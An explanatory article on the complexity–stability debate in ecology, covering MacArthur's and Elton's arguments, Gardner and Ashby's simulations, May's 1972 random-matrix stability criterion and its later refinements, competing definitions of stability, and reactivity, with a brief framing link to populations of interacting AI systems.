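# The complexity–stability debate in ecology and what it implies for populations of interacting AI systems

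## Why did ecologists expect complex ecosystems to be stable?

The complexity–stability debate in ecology is about whether a community with many species and many links between them is more or less stable than a simple one. Most of these links are feeding relations, which together form a food web, but species also compete for space, light and food, and some benefit each other. Until about 1970, most ecologists thought complexity made a community more stable. In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had moved into ecology, showed that large communities assembled at random tend to be unstable, and ecologists have been trying to reconcile that result with real ecosystems ever since.

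Dunne, in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability*, traces the belief that complex ecosystems are stable back at least to Stephen Forbes in 1880, when ecology was barely a separate science. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold wrote about it in the 1940s, and Simberloff and Ricciardi (2020), in *Foreword to Chapter Eight*, say his friend Charles Elton probably picked it up from him. It became the consensus in the 1950s, when ecologists began to argue for it explicitly.

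### Many paths for energy

Plants capture energy from sunlight, and that energy moves up the food web as one species eats another. In *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*, MacArthur (1955) took up an idea from Eugene Odum's 1953 textbook that a community is more stable when this energy can follow more alternative paths. He defined a community as more stable the less its other species change when one species becomes abnormally common or rare.

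When a species becomes too common and many predators eat it, the surplus spreads across all of them. If it eats many kinds of prey, its larger population takes a little more of each without devastating any. A species that has become scarce benefits in a similar way, because predators with plenty of other food can eat less of it and still maintain their own numbers.

MacArthur then turned the idea into a number. Trace every route that energy can take from the bottom of the web to the top, and let pᵢ be the share that travels along route i. Then

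stability = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A single food chain has one route, so p = 1 and the stability is zero. Four equally used routes give a stability of log 4, or about 1.39 in natural logarithms. The formula is the same as that for entropy in information theory.

All of this was reasoning, and the formula supports it less than it may seem to. MacArthur required the measure to be lowest when each species has just one predator and one prey, and to rise as links multiply. He then chose a function that met those requirements and one more, which he described as arbitrary. Stability therefore increases with the number of links by definition. He did connect the measure to an observation, that animal numbers in the Arctic vary a great deal. He suggested that the Arctic has so few species that even broad diets cannot supply enough routes, whereas the tropics have enough species for each to specialise. He called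 this explanation plausible but did not test it.

In the same paper, MacArthur also proved that populations settle to constant levels whatever the shape of the food web, provided that the energy supply is steady, each species holds energy for a fixed time before passing it on, and each population simply rises and falls with its food supply. The last condition rules out a predator that overeats and then starves. Because real populations do fluctuate, he concluded that something like this must happen in nature, although his energy measure does not capture it.

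### Islands, crop fields and orchards

Elton, who founded the Bureau of Animal Population at Oxford, approached the question through pests and invasions. In *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*, Elton (1958) argued that simple communities are more prone than rich ones to destructive swings in numbers and to invasion. He thought that if this was even roughly true, modern farming was heading for danger. He gave six kinds of evidence but warned that so short a summary could only introduce his view, not prove it.

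His first argument was mathematical. In models with one prey species and one enemy, both populations fluctuate conspicuously even in a constant climate. He cited no particular model, but Simberloff and Ricciardi are sure that he meant the Lotka–Volterra equations of the 1920s, the standard description of a predator and its prey. The argument is incomplete because it also requires models with more species to fluctuate less. Dougoud, Vinckenbosch and colleagues (2018) point out in *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* that nobody had tested this at the time.

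The second kind of evidence was experimental. In the 1930s the Russian ecologist G. F. Gause kept one prey species with one predator species in the laboratory, using protozoa and mites, and found that one or both tended to die out. Giving the prey somewhere to hide either starved the predator or only delayed extinction. Occasionally adding a few individuals from outside kept both species going, though their numbers oscillated strongly. These were real observations, but again only of very simple systems, with no richer community for comparison.

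Elton used field observations to compare simple communities with rich ones. Small islands, which have few native species, seemed to suffer more from invaders than continents did. Outbreaks and invasions happened most often on cultivated land, where people plant foreign crops without their full set of associated animals, grow them in large single-species stands, and kill much of the other life that appears there. Elton admitted exceptions, such as the American grey squirrel in English woods, but the rich woodland at Wytham, which he knew well, had only three or four prominent foreign invaders. His evidence for tropical forests was weaker. It began with a conversation with three forest officers, from British Guiana, British Honduras and tropical India, one of whom remarked that they did not have insect outbreaks in their forests. Elton added a Dutch forest ecologist's theory that a rich forest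 always holds enough enemies and parasites to suppress any species that starts to multiply.

He found something closer to an experiment in the orchards of Nova Scotia. Growers sprayed against apple scab, a fungus, and at some point the chemicals in one spray changed. Scale insects then multiplied enormously on the bark and twigs. Entomologists found that the old spray had killed the scale insects along with one of their enemies and one of their parasites. The new spray still killed the enemy and the parasite but spared the scale insects.

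The field evidence is hard to attribute to the number of species, because a wheat field differs from a forest in many other ways. Clearing and ploughing free up light and nutrients that an invading plant can use, which can favour invaders whatever the species count. Later studies reviewed by Simberloff and Ricciardi found that places with more native species are sometimes less invaded and sometimes more, depending on the site, the kind of organism and the scale of the survey. In 1973 Elton withdrew the claim about tropical forests, having come to attribute the earlier lack of outbreaks to the extent of undisturbed forest. The orchard case holds up best, but it is evidence that two particular enemies were holding down a particular pest, and we can learn rather little from it about the effect of the number of species.

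### Turning a community into a table of numbers

None of these arguments involved tracking many populations at once over time. Doing so requires mathematics, and Dunne notes that most ecologists of the period doubted that mathematics had much to offer them.

Each population grows or shrinks at a rate that depends on its own abundance and the abundances of the others. At an equilibrium, all these rates are zero, so every population stays the same size. An equilibrium is ecologically meaningful only if every species in it has a positive abundance, which ecologists call feasibility.

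Now disturb the community slightly, and let xᵢ be the distance of species i from its equilibrium abundance. As long as the disturbances are small, one can ignore their squares and products. What remains, in the standard derivation that lecture notes from MIT set out, is one linear equation for each species:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₛxₛ

Each coefficient aᵢⱼ gives the effect of a small change in species j on the growth of species i. The coefficients form a square table called the community matrix. The diagonal entries are the effects of each species on itself, and the other entries are the effects of species on one another. The diagonal entries are usually negative, because a population above its equilibrium tends to run short of food or space. Their size is the self-regulation, d.

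Three more numbers describe how complex the community is. Species richness, S, is the number of species. Connectance, C, is the share of possible links that exist. Ten species have 90 possible effects on one another (each of the ten on each of the other nine), so if 18 of those are not zero, C is 0.2. Interaction strength, σ, is the typical size of an effect where a link exists, measured as the standard deviation of the non-zero off-diagonal entries. It leaves out the zeros because C already accounts for them.

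Whether the community returns to equilibrium depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix. Some combinations of disturbances keep their proportions over time, so the whole pattern grows or fades at a single rate. That rate is an eigenvalue, λ, and the size of the pattern changes as e^(λt). The disturbance dies away if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. If λ is a complex number, the disturbance oscillates, and the real part of λ determines whether the oscillations grow or fade. A community of S species has S eigenvalues. It is locally stable, meaning that it returns to equilibrium after any small disturbance, only if all S have negative real parts.

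### An example with two species

Let each of two species have a self-effect of −1, let a be the effect of species 2 on species 1, and let b be the effect of species 1 on species 2:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a·x₂

dx₂/dt = b·x₁ − x₂

The eigenvalues are the solutions of (−1 − λ)² = ab, which gives

λ = −1 ± √(ab)

| Pair | a | b | Eigenvalues | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak competitors | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 and −1.5 | Both species return to equilibrium |
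| Strong competitors | −2 | −2 | +1 and −3 | One species rises while the other falls |
| Predator and prey | 2 | −2 | −1 ± 2i | Both return, in shrinking swings |

With weak competition, each species limits itself more than it limits its rival. A disturbance that raises one species and lowers the other by the same amount has the slower of the two rates, −0.5, but it still fades. With strong competition, the same disturbance grows at a rate of +1, because a small gain by species 1 reduces species 2, which weakens the competition species 1 faces and lets it gain more. Two species that help each other have the same eigenvalues as two that compete with the same strength, because only the product ab enters the formula.

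A predator and its prey have effects of opposite sign on each other, so ab is negative and its square root is imaginary. The real part of each eigenvalue therefore stays at −1 however strong the interaction is. With a = 2 and b = −2, a disturbance completes one full swing in about 3.1 units of time and shrinks to roughly 4 percent of its earlier size. With a = 20 and b = −20, the swings are ten times as fast but fade at the same rate.

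The formula also helps explain the fluctuations that Elton, in his first argument, cited as a weakness of simple communities. In the basic Lotka–Volterra model, neither species regulates itself, so the −1 drops out of the formula, the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, and the populations cycle forever. Adding self-regulation brings the two populations to a steady state, even with no additional species. The fluctuations are therefore due at least as much to the missing self-regulation as to the small number of species.

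### Gardner and Ashby try larger systems

The calculation is easy to do by hand for two species. For larger numbers, Mark Gardner and W. Ross Ashby, at the University of Illinois, used a computer. Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things, and both were interested in large systems of any kind. Gardner had described the method two years before their joint paper, in a report he wrote under Ashby's guidance.

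Gardner (1968), in *Critical Degenerateness in Large Linear Systems*, filled matrices with random numbers. Each variable's effect on itself ranged from −1.0 to −0.1, so each would have been stable on its own. The effects between variables ranged from −1.0 to +1.0, with an adjustable share set to zero. Gardner then used a standard algebraic test to check whether any eigenvalue had a positive real part. Checking every possible ten-variable matrix on the laboratory's IBM 7094 would have taken about 10⁹⁴ years, so Gardner drew samples.

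He expected links to destabilize a system because they can form feedback loops. If one variable affects a second but nothing leads back to the first, the effect passes through once and dies out. A self-regulating system without feedback loops between its variables is therefore stable, however strong its links. The product ab in the two-species example represents the smallest possible loop. Adding links creates more loops, and some of them will amplify a disturbance.

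The samples confirmed this. In systems of up to about six variables, the chance of stability rose smoothly as Gardner removed links. In systems of seven to ten, the change was surprisingly sharp, with the chance jumping from low to high as the share of possible links fell through a narrow range. For a 75 percent chance of stability, a system of 4 variables could have at most about 42 percent of its possible links, one of 7 variables about 23 percent, and one of 10 about 17 percent. In each case, that is between one and two incoming links per variable.

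In a 1970 paper in *Nature*, Gardner and Ashby suggested that large, randomly connected systems are stable up to a critical connectance and then suddenly become unstable. Odum, MacArthur and Elton had led ecologists to expect nearly the opposite, though they did not all mean the same thing by stability. Gardner and Ashby meant a return to equilibrium, whereas MacArthur had measured how far a disturbance to one species spreads to the rest, and Elton had worried about outbreaks and invaders. Gardner and Ashby had also tested only systems of 4, 7 and 10 variables. Gardner could only guess at the trend in larger systems, and thought that the share of links that must be missing might level off at around 90 percent. May's theorem of 1972 settled how the limit changes with size. Since nothing in the calculation is specific to living things, people now ask the same question about AI systems, which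 increasingly act on one another's outputs and may be stable individually but not together.

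## What did Robert May prove, and under which assumptions?

Gardner and Ashby had only computer samples of small systems. In a two-page paper in *Nature* in August 1972, May derived the limit for large ones. For a random community with species richness S, connectance C, interaction strength σ and self-regulation d, the condition for stability is

σ√(SC) < d

A large random community is almost certainly locally stable if it meets this condition and almost certainly unstable if it does not. More species, more links and stronger links all increase the left-hand side and so move a community towards instability.

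### Drawing a community at random

May started from a community at equilibrium and considered only small disturbances, so stability depended entirely on the eigenvalues of the community matrix. Because nobody had measured the entries of that matrix for a large ecosystem, May drew them at random.

May set every diagonal entry to −1, so the unit of time is how long one species takes to recover on its own. If we write −d instead, the strength of self-regulation appears explicitly in the result. Each off-diagonal entry is zero with probability 1 − C. Otherwise it is a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, as likely to be positive as negative.

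Only this draw is random, and each resulting matrix is either stable or unstable. "Almost certainly unstable" means that nearly all matrices drawn this way are unstable, not that a given community has some chance of collapsing each year.

May took the idea of using random matrices from nuclear physics. Eugene Wigner had replaced the equations for a heavy nucleus, which were too complicated to write down, with a large random matrix, and this reproduced many features of the measured energy levels. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024) explains that this worked because those features are typical of any sufficiently complex system and do not depend on the details of a particular nucleus. Wigner's matrices were symmetric, but a fox does not affect a rabbit in the same way that the rabbit affects the fox, so May had to adapt the argument.

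### Why the eigenvalues fill a disc

Leave out the self-effects for now, and let B be the matrix that contains only the random links. Take a disturbance x of length 1, meaning that the squares of its entries add up to 1, and multiply it by B. The new entry for species i is

bᵢ₁x₁ + bᵢ₂x₂ + … + bᵢₛxₛ

These terms have random signs and largely cancel. What adds up is their variances. Each bᵢⱼ has variance Cσ², because a link exists with probability C and has variance σ² when it does. The new entry for each species therefore also has variance Cσ², and adding the squares over all S species gives about SCσ². So B stretches a typical disturbance by a factor of

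R = σ√(SC)

The square root appears because random positive and negative effects partly cancel. The combined effect on a species with a hundred random links is about ten times the effect on a species with one.

Multiplying by B many times stretches the disturbance by a factor of about R each time. If B had an eigenvalue much larger than R, the disturbance would eventually grow faster than that, so all the eigenvalues should lie within about R of zero. May's own argument, in a footnote, also relied on high powers of B.

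Eigenvalues can be complex numbers, u + iv, so they form a cloud of points in a plane. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero for B, so the cloud is centred at zero. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all the products bᵢⱼbⱼᵢ, which averages zero because the two effects in each pair are independent. The real part of (u + iv)² is u² − v², so the cloud must be about as wide as it is tall.

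This makes a disc plausible but doesn't prove it. The full result, called the circular law, is that the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disc of radius R as S grows. Cui and colleagues trace it to Jean Ginibre, who worked out the distribution for a special class of random matrices in the 1960s, and to Girko, after whom the general law is named.

Putting the self-effects back subtracts d from every eigenvalue. This moves the disc to the left without changing its size, so its centre is at −d and its rightmost point is at −d + σ√(SC). The community is stable if that point is below zero, which is May's condition. Jacquet (2016) points out that a community can therefore be stabilised either by strengthening self-regulation, which moves the disc to the left, or by reducing complexity, which shrinks it.

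The change from stable to unstable is sharp in large communities because the edge of the disc hardly varies from one random matrix to the next. A couple of unusually strong links can move the largest eigenvalue a long way in a matrix for four species, but a matrix for 100 species has 9,900 off-diagonal entries, and their individual differences average out. Although May derived his formula for very large systems, it was within 30 percent of Gardner and Ashby's simulations even for four variables.

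### How many species can a random community hold?

Solving May's condition for S gives the largest number of species:

S = d² / (σ²C)

With d = 1, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the limit is 1 / (0.25 × 0.1) = 40 species. Halving σ to 0.25 raises the limit to 160, because it is inversely proportional to σ². Doubling C to 0.2 while keeping σ at 0.5 lowers the limit to 20.

The formula also gives the speed of return on the way to the limit. With the original values of d, σ and C:

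| Species | σ√(SC) | Rightmost eigenvalue | Slowest part of a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.50 | Halves in about 1.4 units of time |
| 20 | 0.71 | −0.29 | Halves in about 2.4 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0 | Neither grows nor fades |
| 80 | 1.41 | +0.41 | Doubles in about 1.7 |
| 160 | 2.00 | +1.00 | Doubles in about 0.7 |

A community of 20 species is still stable, but it recovers more slowly than one of 10.

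The product SC is roughly the number of other species that affect each species directly. In this example, its limit is 4. In the lecture notes *Random matrix theory*, Baron (2026) stresses that stability depends on this number rather than on the total number of species, which May had also noted. A community of 1,000 species with three incoming links each has σ√(SC) = 0.87 and should be stable, although Baron warns that very sparse networks need more careful calculations. So under May's result, adding species is destabilising only if connectance stays the same or does not fall too fast.

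The same goes for interaction strength. If a predator with twice as many kinds of prey depends half as much on each, σ falls as S rises. A conference abstract, *Stability of large systems*, reports that under reasonable assumptions of this kind, larger systems become more stable against disturbances to their state but less able to maintain their behaviour when the interactions themselves change. On that account, MacArthur and May were each partly right.

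### Was the proof correct?

May's paper gave a heuristic argument, and mathematicians later found that its claim was too general. *The stability of large random matrices and their products* (Joel Cohen and Charles Newman, 1984) gives precise conditions under which large random systems are stable or unstable. It also gives counterexamples to May's claim and to a version that Harold Hastings published in 1982.

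May's formula works when S is large and each species has a good number of links, none of which dominates the rest. It can fail when links are rare but very strong. Suppose each species has an average of 0.5 incoming links and σ = 10. Then σ√(SC) is about 7, far above d = 1, so the formula predicts instability. But with so few links, a large random network has no feedback loops between species about 82 percent of the time, and without loops these self-regulating species return to equilibrium however strong the links are.

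The theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists, that the effects of species on one another are independent and average zero, that all species regulate themselves equally, and that disturbances are small. Some of these assumptions matter much more than others.

### What if the average effect is not zero?

In a community where most species help each other, the average effect is positive, and in one where most compete it is negative. Let m be the average of all the off-diagonal entries, including the zeros. Now raise every species by the same amount. Each species feels −d from itself and about (S − 1)m from all the others together, so this disturbance grows or fades at a rate of about

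−d + (S − 1)m

*Effect of population abundances on the stability of large random ecosystems* (Gibbs, Grilli and colleagues, 2018) gives this value as the position of a single eigenvalue that lies outside the disc when m is large enough. The eigenvalue moves in proportion to S, while the edge of the disc moves in proportion to √S, so even if m is only slightly positive, the eigenvalue eventually passes the edge as S grows. With d = 1, it reaches zero at 101 species if m = 0.01 and at 51 if m = 0.02, provided the edge of the disc has not reached zero first. A negative m moves the eigenvalue to the left, which does not destabilise the system.

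The two kinds of instability also look different. Baron shows that the populations start to oscillate when the disc crosses zero, but move away from equilibrium together, at an exponential rate, when the outlier crosses.

Assuming that interactions average zero therefore overstates how complex a community of mutual helpers can be while remaining stable. The assumption that interactions are independent also fails in nature, most obviously because a predator's gain is its prey's loss. This pairing turns the disc of eigenvalues into an ellipse, which also moves the limit.

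### What if some species are rare?

May drew the community matrix directly, without saying what model of population growth it came from. This seems to ignore something important. In the Lotka–Volterra model extended to many species, the growth of species i is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ + Aᵢ₁x₁ + … + Aᵢₛxₛ)

where xᵢ is now its abundance, rᵢ is its growth rate when alone, and Aᵢⱼ is the effect of each individual of species j on the growth rate of species i. Near an equilibrium, the entry in the community matrix is Aᵢⱼ multiplied by the abundance of species i. All the entries in a row therefore share a factor, and they are not independent as May had assumed. Most real communities have a few abundant species and many rare ones, so these factors vary a great deal.

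With two species, this makes no difference to stability. The matrix from the earlier example has self-effects of −1 and effects a and b between the species. Multiplying its rows by the abundances x₁ and x₂ gives eigenvalues with the sum −(x₁ + x₂) and the product x₁x₂(1 − ab). For any positive abundances, both eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when ab is less than 1. Rarity weakens a species' self-regulation, but it also weakens the other species' effect on it by the same factor.

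Gibbs and colleagues found that this almost always holds in large random communities too. Unequal abundances change the distribution of the eigenvalues and how fast the community returns to equilibrium. But if the interaction matrix A is stable, the chance that unequal abundances make the community unstable falls exponentially with the number of species. They drew the abundances independently of the interactions, which amounts to giving each species whatever growth rate its abundance requires. In a real community, abundances depend partly on the interactions. Still, the result is good evidence that leaving out abundances did not lead May to the wrong conclusion.

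*Stability of Ecological Systems* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2023), a review of the theory, reports that moderate differences in self-regulation between species also hardly move the eigenvalues, so one can use the average for d. When self-regulation varies much more than the links do, the outcome depends on which species regulate themselves weakly. The level of d is a bigger concern than its variation. The review describes a study by Barabás and colleagues, which found that food webs based on field data are stable only if most of their species regulate themselves strongly, a condition that May's model assumes.

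### What happens beyond the limit?

The community matrix describes a community's dynamics only near one equilibrium. Ipsen (2017) notes in *May-Wigner transition in large random dynamical systems* that May's model does not determine how many equilibria there are, or whether a community would return to one after a large disturbance. The model also does not predict where an unstable community goes, because its linear equations, in which the disturbance grows exponentially, are accurate only while the disturbance is small. May assumed an equilibrium at the outset, so he did not ask whether one exists with every species at a positive abundance.

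Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2015), in *Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition*, built a version without the restriction to small disturbances. Each variable returns towards zero at a rate d, while a random smooth function of all the variables pushes it around:

dxᵢ/dt = −d·xᵢ + fᵢ(x₁, …, xₛ)

Close to any one of its equilibria, this reduces to May's model with every link present. They then counted the equilibria. The answer depends on the ratio q = d / (σ√S), which May's condition requires to be above 1. In large systems with q above 1, there is on average exactly one equilibrium. Below 1, the average number grows as e^(kS), where

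k = ½(q² − 1) − ln q

For q = ½, k is about 0.32, so a system of 100 variables has on average around 10¹⁴ equilibria. The switch between the two regimes happens over a range of q that shrinks as 1/√S, so it is sharp here too.

Ben Arous, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2020) found in *Counting equilibria of large complex systems by instability index* that whether a system with 10¹⁴ equilibria has a stable one depends on the kind of interaction. Part of the random push can move the whole system downhill on a single landscape, while the rest makes it circulate. If the two parts are equally strong, only about one equilibrium in 10¹⁶ is stable in the example above, so a typical system has none. If the downhill part makes up more than about 65 percent of the push, there are many stable equilibria, though they are still a tiny minority. The circulating part matters in ecology because a purely downhill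 system would require any two species to affect each other equally.

These figures compare averages, which a few unusual systems with enormous numbers of equilibria can dominate. The model also lets its variables become negative, which populations cannot, and Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko themselves call it a toy model with limited practical significance for real ecosystems. They also point out that species can persist without a stable equilibrium, because their numbers can cycle or fluctuate chaotically without any of them dying out. This applies to May's theorem generally.

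### Can more species make a community more stable?

All the results so far agree with May that complexity destabilises. In *Diversity begets stability* (2024), Ian Hatton, Onofrio Mazzarisi and colleagues found the opposite for competing species whose total growth rises less than proportionally with their biomass x, for instance as x^(3/4). Growth per unit of biomass then falls as a population gets larger and rises as it gets smaller.

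Adding competitors to such a community lowers the abundance of every species. In the Lotka–Volterra model, when a species falls to one-sixteenth of its former abundance, its self-regulation and the effect of each competitor on it both fall to one-sixteenth, so the balance between them does not change. With x^(3/4) growth, the effect of each competitor also falls to one-sixteenth, but self-regulation doubles. May had assumed that d and σ stay fixed when species are added. Here, adding species raises d and lowers σ, and both changes favour stability.

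Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, derived a general rule for competing species. Let a species' own growth scale as x^α and its sensitivity to competitors as x^β. The number of species has a maximum if α is greater than β, as in May's theorem, and a minimum if α is less than β. In the Lotka–Volterra model, α and β are equal, so average competition sets no limit of its own, but random variation in the links restores May's limit.

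If all species are identical and limit themselves only through their x^(3/4) growth, each species' self-regulation at equilibrium is (S − 1)/4 times the effect of any one competitor. As with the two competitors earlier, the community is stable only if each species limits itself more than it limits another, so it needs more than five species. In simulations, Mazzarisi and Smerlak found the same reversal when the interactions were random, and also when the exponents differed somewhat between species.

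The model's weak point is its treatment of very rare species. If growth scales as x^(3/4), growth per individual scales as x^(−1/4), which becomes infinite as x approaches zero. In *Unpacking sublinear growth*, Aguadé-Gorgorió, Lajaaiti and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unrealistic and makes extinction through competition impossible by construction. When they reran the model with species dying out below two individuals, adding species drove some to extinction, much as in the Lotka–Volterra model. However, the remaining communities were still more likely to be stable if they had started with more species.

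The reversal therefore holds in part. More competitors can make an equilibrium more stable if growth does slow down in this way, but that does not explain how so many species coexist in the first place. The reversal also depends on growth scaling as x^(3/4) while competition does not, and it is unclear why they should differ.

### What May concluded

May claimed less than people often attribute to him. In the 1972 paper, he concluded that models of this kind become unstable when links are too many or too strong, and that the effect is greater with more species. He also suggested that species with many links should have weak ones, and that communities do better when their links are arranged in blocks, but he said these suggestions were qualitative at most. He noted that ecologists had observed both patterns in nature.

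Others have stated the result much more strongly. Allesina and Tang (2011) begin *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* by saying May proved that sufficiently large or complex ecological networks have a close to zero probability of persisting. But the theorem is about whether a system returns to an equilibrium, and species can persist without one. It also assumes that networks are wired at random, and the rest of their paper shows how much the result changes when they are not.

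May refuted the belief that complexity is enough to make a community stable. One class of counterexamples is sufficient for this, and Baron describes May's model as such a counterexample. The model does not prove that complexity always destabilises a community, and the competitive models of 2024 are counterexamples to that claim.

A species-rich forest that has lasted for thousands of years is consistent with the theorem, because its links may be far from random, its species may regulate themselves strongly enough to keep it stable, or its populations may persist without settling to an equilibrium. May accepted that such ecosystems exist and wanted ecologists to work out what he called the "devious strategies of nature" that allow them to survive.

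## What does "stable" mean, and how does the answer change with it?

A community can be stable in one sense and unstable in another, so May's theorem and Elton's claim that communities with more species suffer fewer outbreaks and invasions could both be true of the same forest. Some of the disagreement over complexity and stability was therefore about what to measure.

Pimm (1984), in *The complexity and stability of ecosystems*, blamed the confusion on the many meanings of "complexity" and "stability", and noted that ecologists had not yet asked most of the possible questions about them. Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, counted 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts.

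Theorists and field ecologists have continued to measure different kinds of stability. Donohue, Hillebrand and colleagues (2016), in *Navigating the complexity of ecological stability*, surveyed 354 papers that measured stability. Of the theoretical studies, 57 percent examined local stability, as May had, compared with only 4 percent of the empirical studies. Most of the empirical studies measured variability, which only 18 percent of the theoretical studies examined.

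### The main measures

Ecologists distinguish pulses, which are brief disturbances such as floods or fires, from presses, which are lasting ones such as a warmer climate. May's theorem is about small pulses. *Stability and Diversity of Ecosystems* (Ives and Carpenter, 2007) describes a press experiment in which researchers divided a lake with a watertight membrane and acidified one half.

| Measure | A community is more stable if |
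|---|---|
| Local stability | it returns to equilibrium after any small disturbance (yes or no) |
| Return speed, or resilience | it returns faster |
| Resistance | a disturbance changes it less |
| Persistence | it keeps the same state, for instance the same species, for longer |
| Variability | it fluctuates less relative to its mean |
| Alternative stable states | it has fewer states in which it could settle |
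| Secondary extinctions | the loss of one species causes fewer further losses |
| Resistance to invaders | fewer newcomers establish themselves |

Suppose a drought kills a tenth of a forest and half of a grassland, and the forest takes 50 years to recover while the grassland takes two. The forest is more resistant and the grassland more resilient, and there is no obvious way to say which is more stable overall. Variability reflects both properties, since a community fluctuates less if shocks change it less or if it recovers faster.

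A community can persist without being locally stable, as when its populations cycle. If it has more than one stable state, it can also be locally stable and still change permanently after a large disturbance. Ives and Carpenter cite shallow Dutch lakes, which can be clear, with mostly green algae, or turbid, with mostly blue-green algae. Once the blue-green algae take over, they shade out the green ones and keep the lake turbid. In 1973 the ecologist C. S. Holling used "resilience" to mean the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it moves to another state, and policymakers often use the word in that sense.

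People may not want an ecosystem to be stable, as with the turbid lake. In an article from the US National Science Foundation, Carpenter described environmental management as destabilising unwanted situations and stabilising preferred ones.

### One population or the total

The answer also depends on whether one measures each population or a total such as biomass. Imagine two grasses. In wet years the first weighs 70 tonnes and the second 30, and in dry years the weights are reversed. Each population swings by 40 percent around its mean, but the total is always 100 tonnes. Clarence Lehman and David Tilman found in 2000 that adding species to models of competing plants can steady the total while making the individual populations more variable.

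Real grasslands can behave like this too. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) added nutrients to grassland plots at 55 sites on five continents (*Multidimensional responses of grassland stability to eutrophication*). The number of species and the composition of the community then varied more over time and changed more in unusually dry or wet seasons, but the stability of the biomass did not change. One likely reason is that when some species disappear, others quickly fill the space. A farmer who only wants hay could call the fertilised grassland as stable as before, even though a botanist would see its species changing more from year to year.

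May's condition requires every population to return to its equilibrium. A community that fails it may therefore still have a fairly steady total.

### One model, thirteen definitions

Ives and Carpenter showed how much the choice of definition matters by applying 13 definitions of stability to a single model. For each number of species, they generated 10,000 random communities of competing species by computer. As the number of species rose, stability increased under four definitions, decreased under six and hardly changed under three.

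The four measures that increased were resistance to repeated shocks, steadiness of total abundance over time, resistance to invaders, and how much surviving species make up for a lost one. Return speed was among the measures that decreased, in line with May's formula. When conditions worsened permanently for every species, total abundance fell on average by as much as it would have without competition.

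Two effects explain much of the pattern. Species respond differently to the weather, so when there are more of them, gains in some tend to offset losses in others and a shock changes the total less. But competition between the species slows the return to equilibrium. Variability depends on both effects. The first outweighed the second with the settings Ives and Carpenter chose, though other settings could reverse that result.

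The tally of four, six and three matters little, since a different list of definitions would give a different tally. Ives and Carpenter also warn that a model this simple is no use for understanding data from real ecosystems. But it does prove that the same communities can give opposite answers under different definitions of stability. They suspected that most field studies in their survey had found diversity stabilising partly because researchers had mostly used measures for which theory tends to predict that result.

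### How one extinction can count both ways

When the most common species was removed, two of the 13 measures supported opposite conclusions about whether communities with more species were more stable. Those communities suffered more secondary extinctions, but their surviving species also replaced more of the lost abundance. In communities of 12 species, total abundance was on average higher after the removal than before.

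A made-up community of three competitors shows how this can happen. Species A holds down B, and B holds down C, while all other effects between them are too weak to matter. Let their equilibrium abundances be

A = 100

B = 200 − 1.5A

C = 50 − 0.5B, or zero if that is negative

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 50 | 25 | 175 |
| After removing A | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

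Without A, B quadruples and drives out C. The loss of one species has led to the loss of another, but the community's total is higher than before. A community with more species has more competitors that can expand when one is lost, but also more species that they can drive out.

Invasions gave a similar result. The richer communities repelled more newcomers, but an invader that got in caused more extinctions. So Elton's claim could be right about how often invasions succeed but wrong about how much damage each one does.

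### Disturbances that grow before they fade

Local stability is about where a community ends up, and the route there can be rough. Yang, Coyte and colleagues (2023), in *Reactivity of complex communities can be more important than stability*, illustrate this with two species, of which only one affects the other. A simplified version is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a·x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂

As before, x₁ and x₂ are distances from equilibrium. There is no feedback loop between the species, so both eigenvalues are −1 whatever the value of a. Now raise both species by 10:

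| Time | Species 2 | Species 1 if a = 0.3 | Species 1 if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.67 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 15.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

With a = 0.3, both species return directly to equilibrium. With a = 3, species 1 first moves more than 50 percent further away, although the eigenvalues are the same.

Ecologists call a community reactive if at least some small disturbances grow at first. Reactivity is the fastest initial growth rate of any disturbance, where the size of a disturbance is √(x₁² + x₂² + …). In this example it equals a/2 − 1, which is −0.85 for a = 0.3 and +0.5 for a = 3. Not every disturbance to a reactive community grows, because if only species 1 is above its equilibrium, it declines from the start.

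To calculate reactivity for a larger community, one replaces the two effects in each pair of species by their average and finds the largest eigenvalue of the new matrix. In May's random communities, averaging halves the variance of the entries. But the new matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues all lie on a line, and they spread twice as far as those of May's matrix would for the same variance. The result is that a large random community is reactive if

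σ√(2SC) > d

This differs from May's condition only in the 2 under the square root, so a random community becomes reactive at half the number of species at which it becomes unstable. With the earlier values of d = 1, σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, the community becomes reactive above 20 species and unstable above 40.

The initial growth of a disturbance can matter more than the eventual return to equilibrium, because a population that falls low enough may die out before it recovers. If a is −3 and a disturbance adds 10 individuals to species 2 alone, species 1 falls by 11 before recovering. If its equilibrium abundance is 12, that leaves about one individual. The equations are inaccurate for changes this large, but a real population could still die out this way. The next disturbance may also arrive before the last one has faded.

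Yang and colleagues simulated food webs of 50 species to see whether this happens. Both reactive and non-reactive webs recovered from a single disturbance, but when disturbances came often, the reactive ones were more likely to lose species. However, the reactive webs had only a tenth as much self-regulation, so they would have recovered more slowly in any case. Some of the extinctions may be due to this slow recovery rather than to the initial growth of the disturbances.

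Reactivity seems to be common. Yang and colleagues found it in all six natural microbial communities for which they had data, though each had only four or five kinds of microbe. Neubert, Caswell and Solow (2008) report in *Reactivity and the transient responses of ecological systems to perturbations* that models of nutrient cycling in lakes and forests can also be highly reactive.

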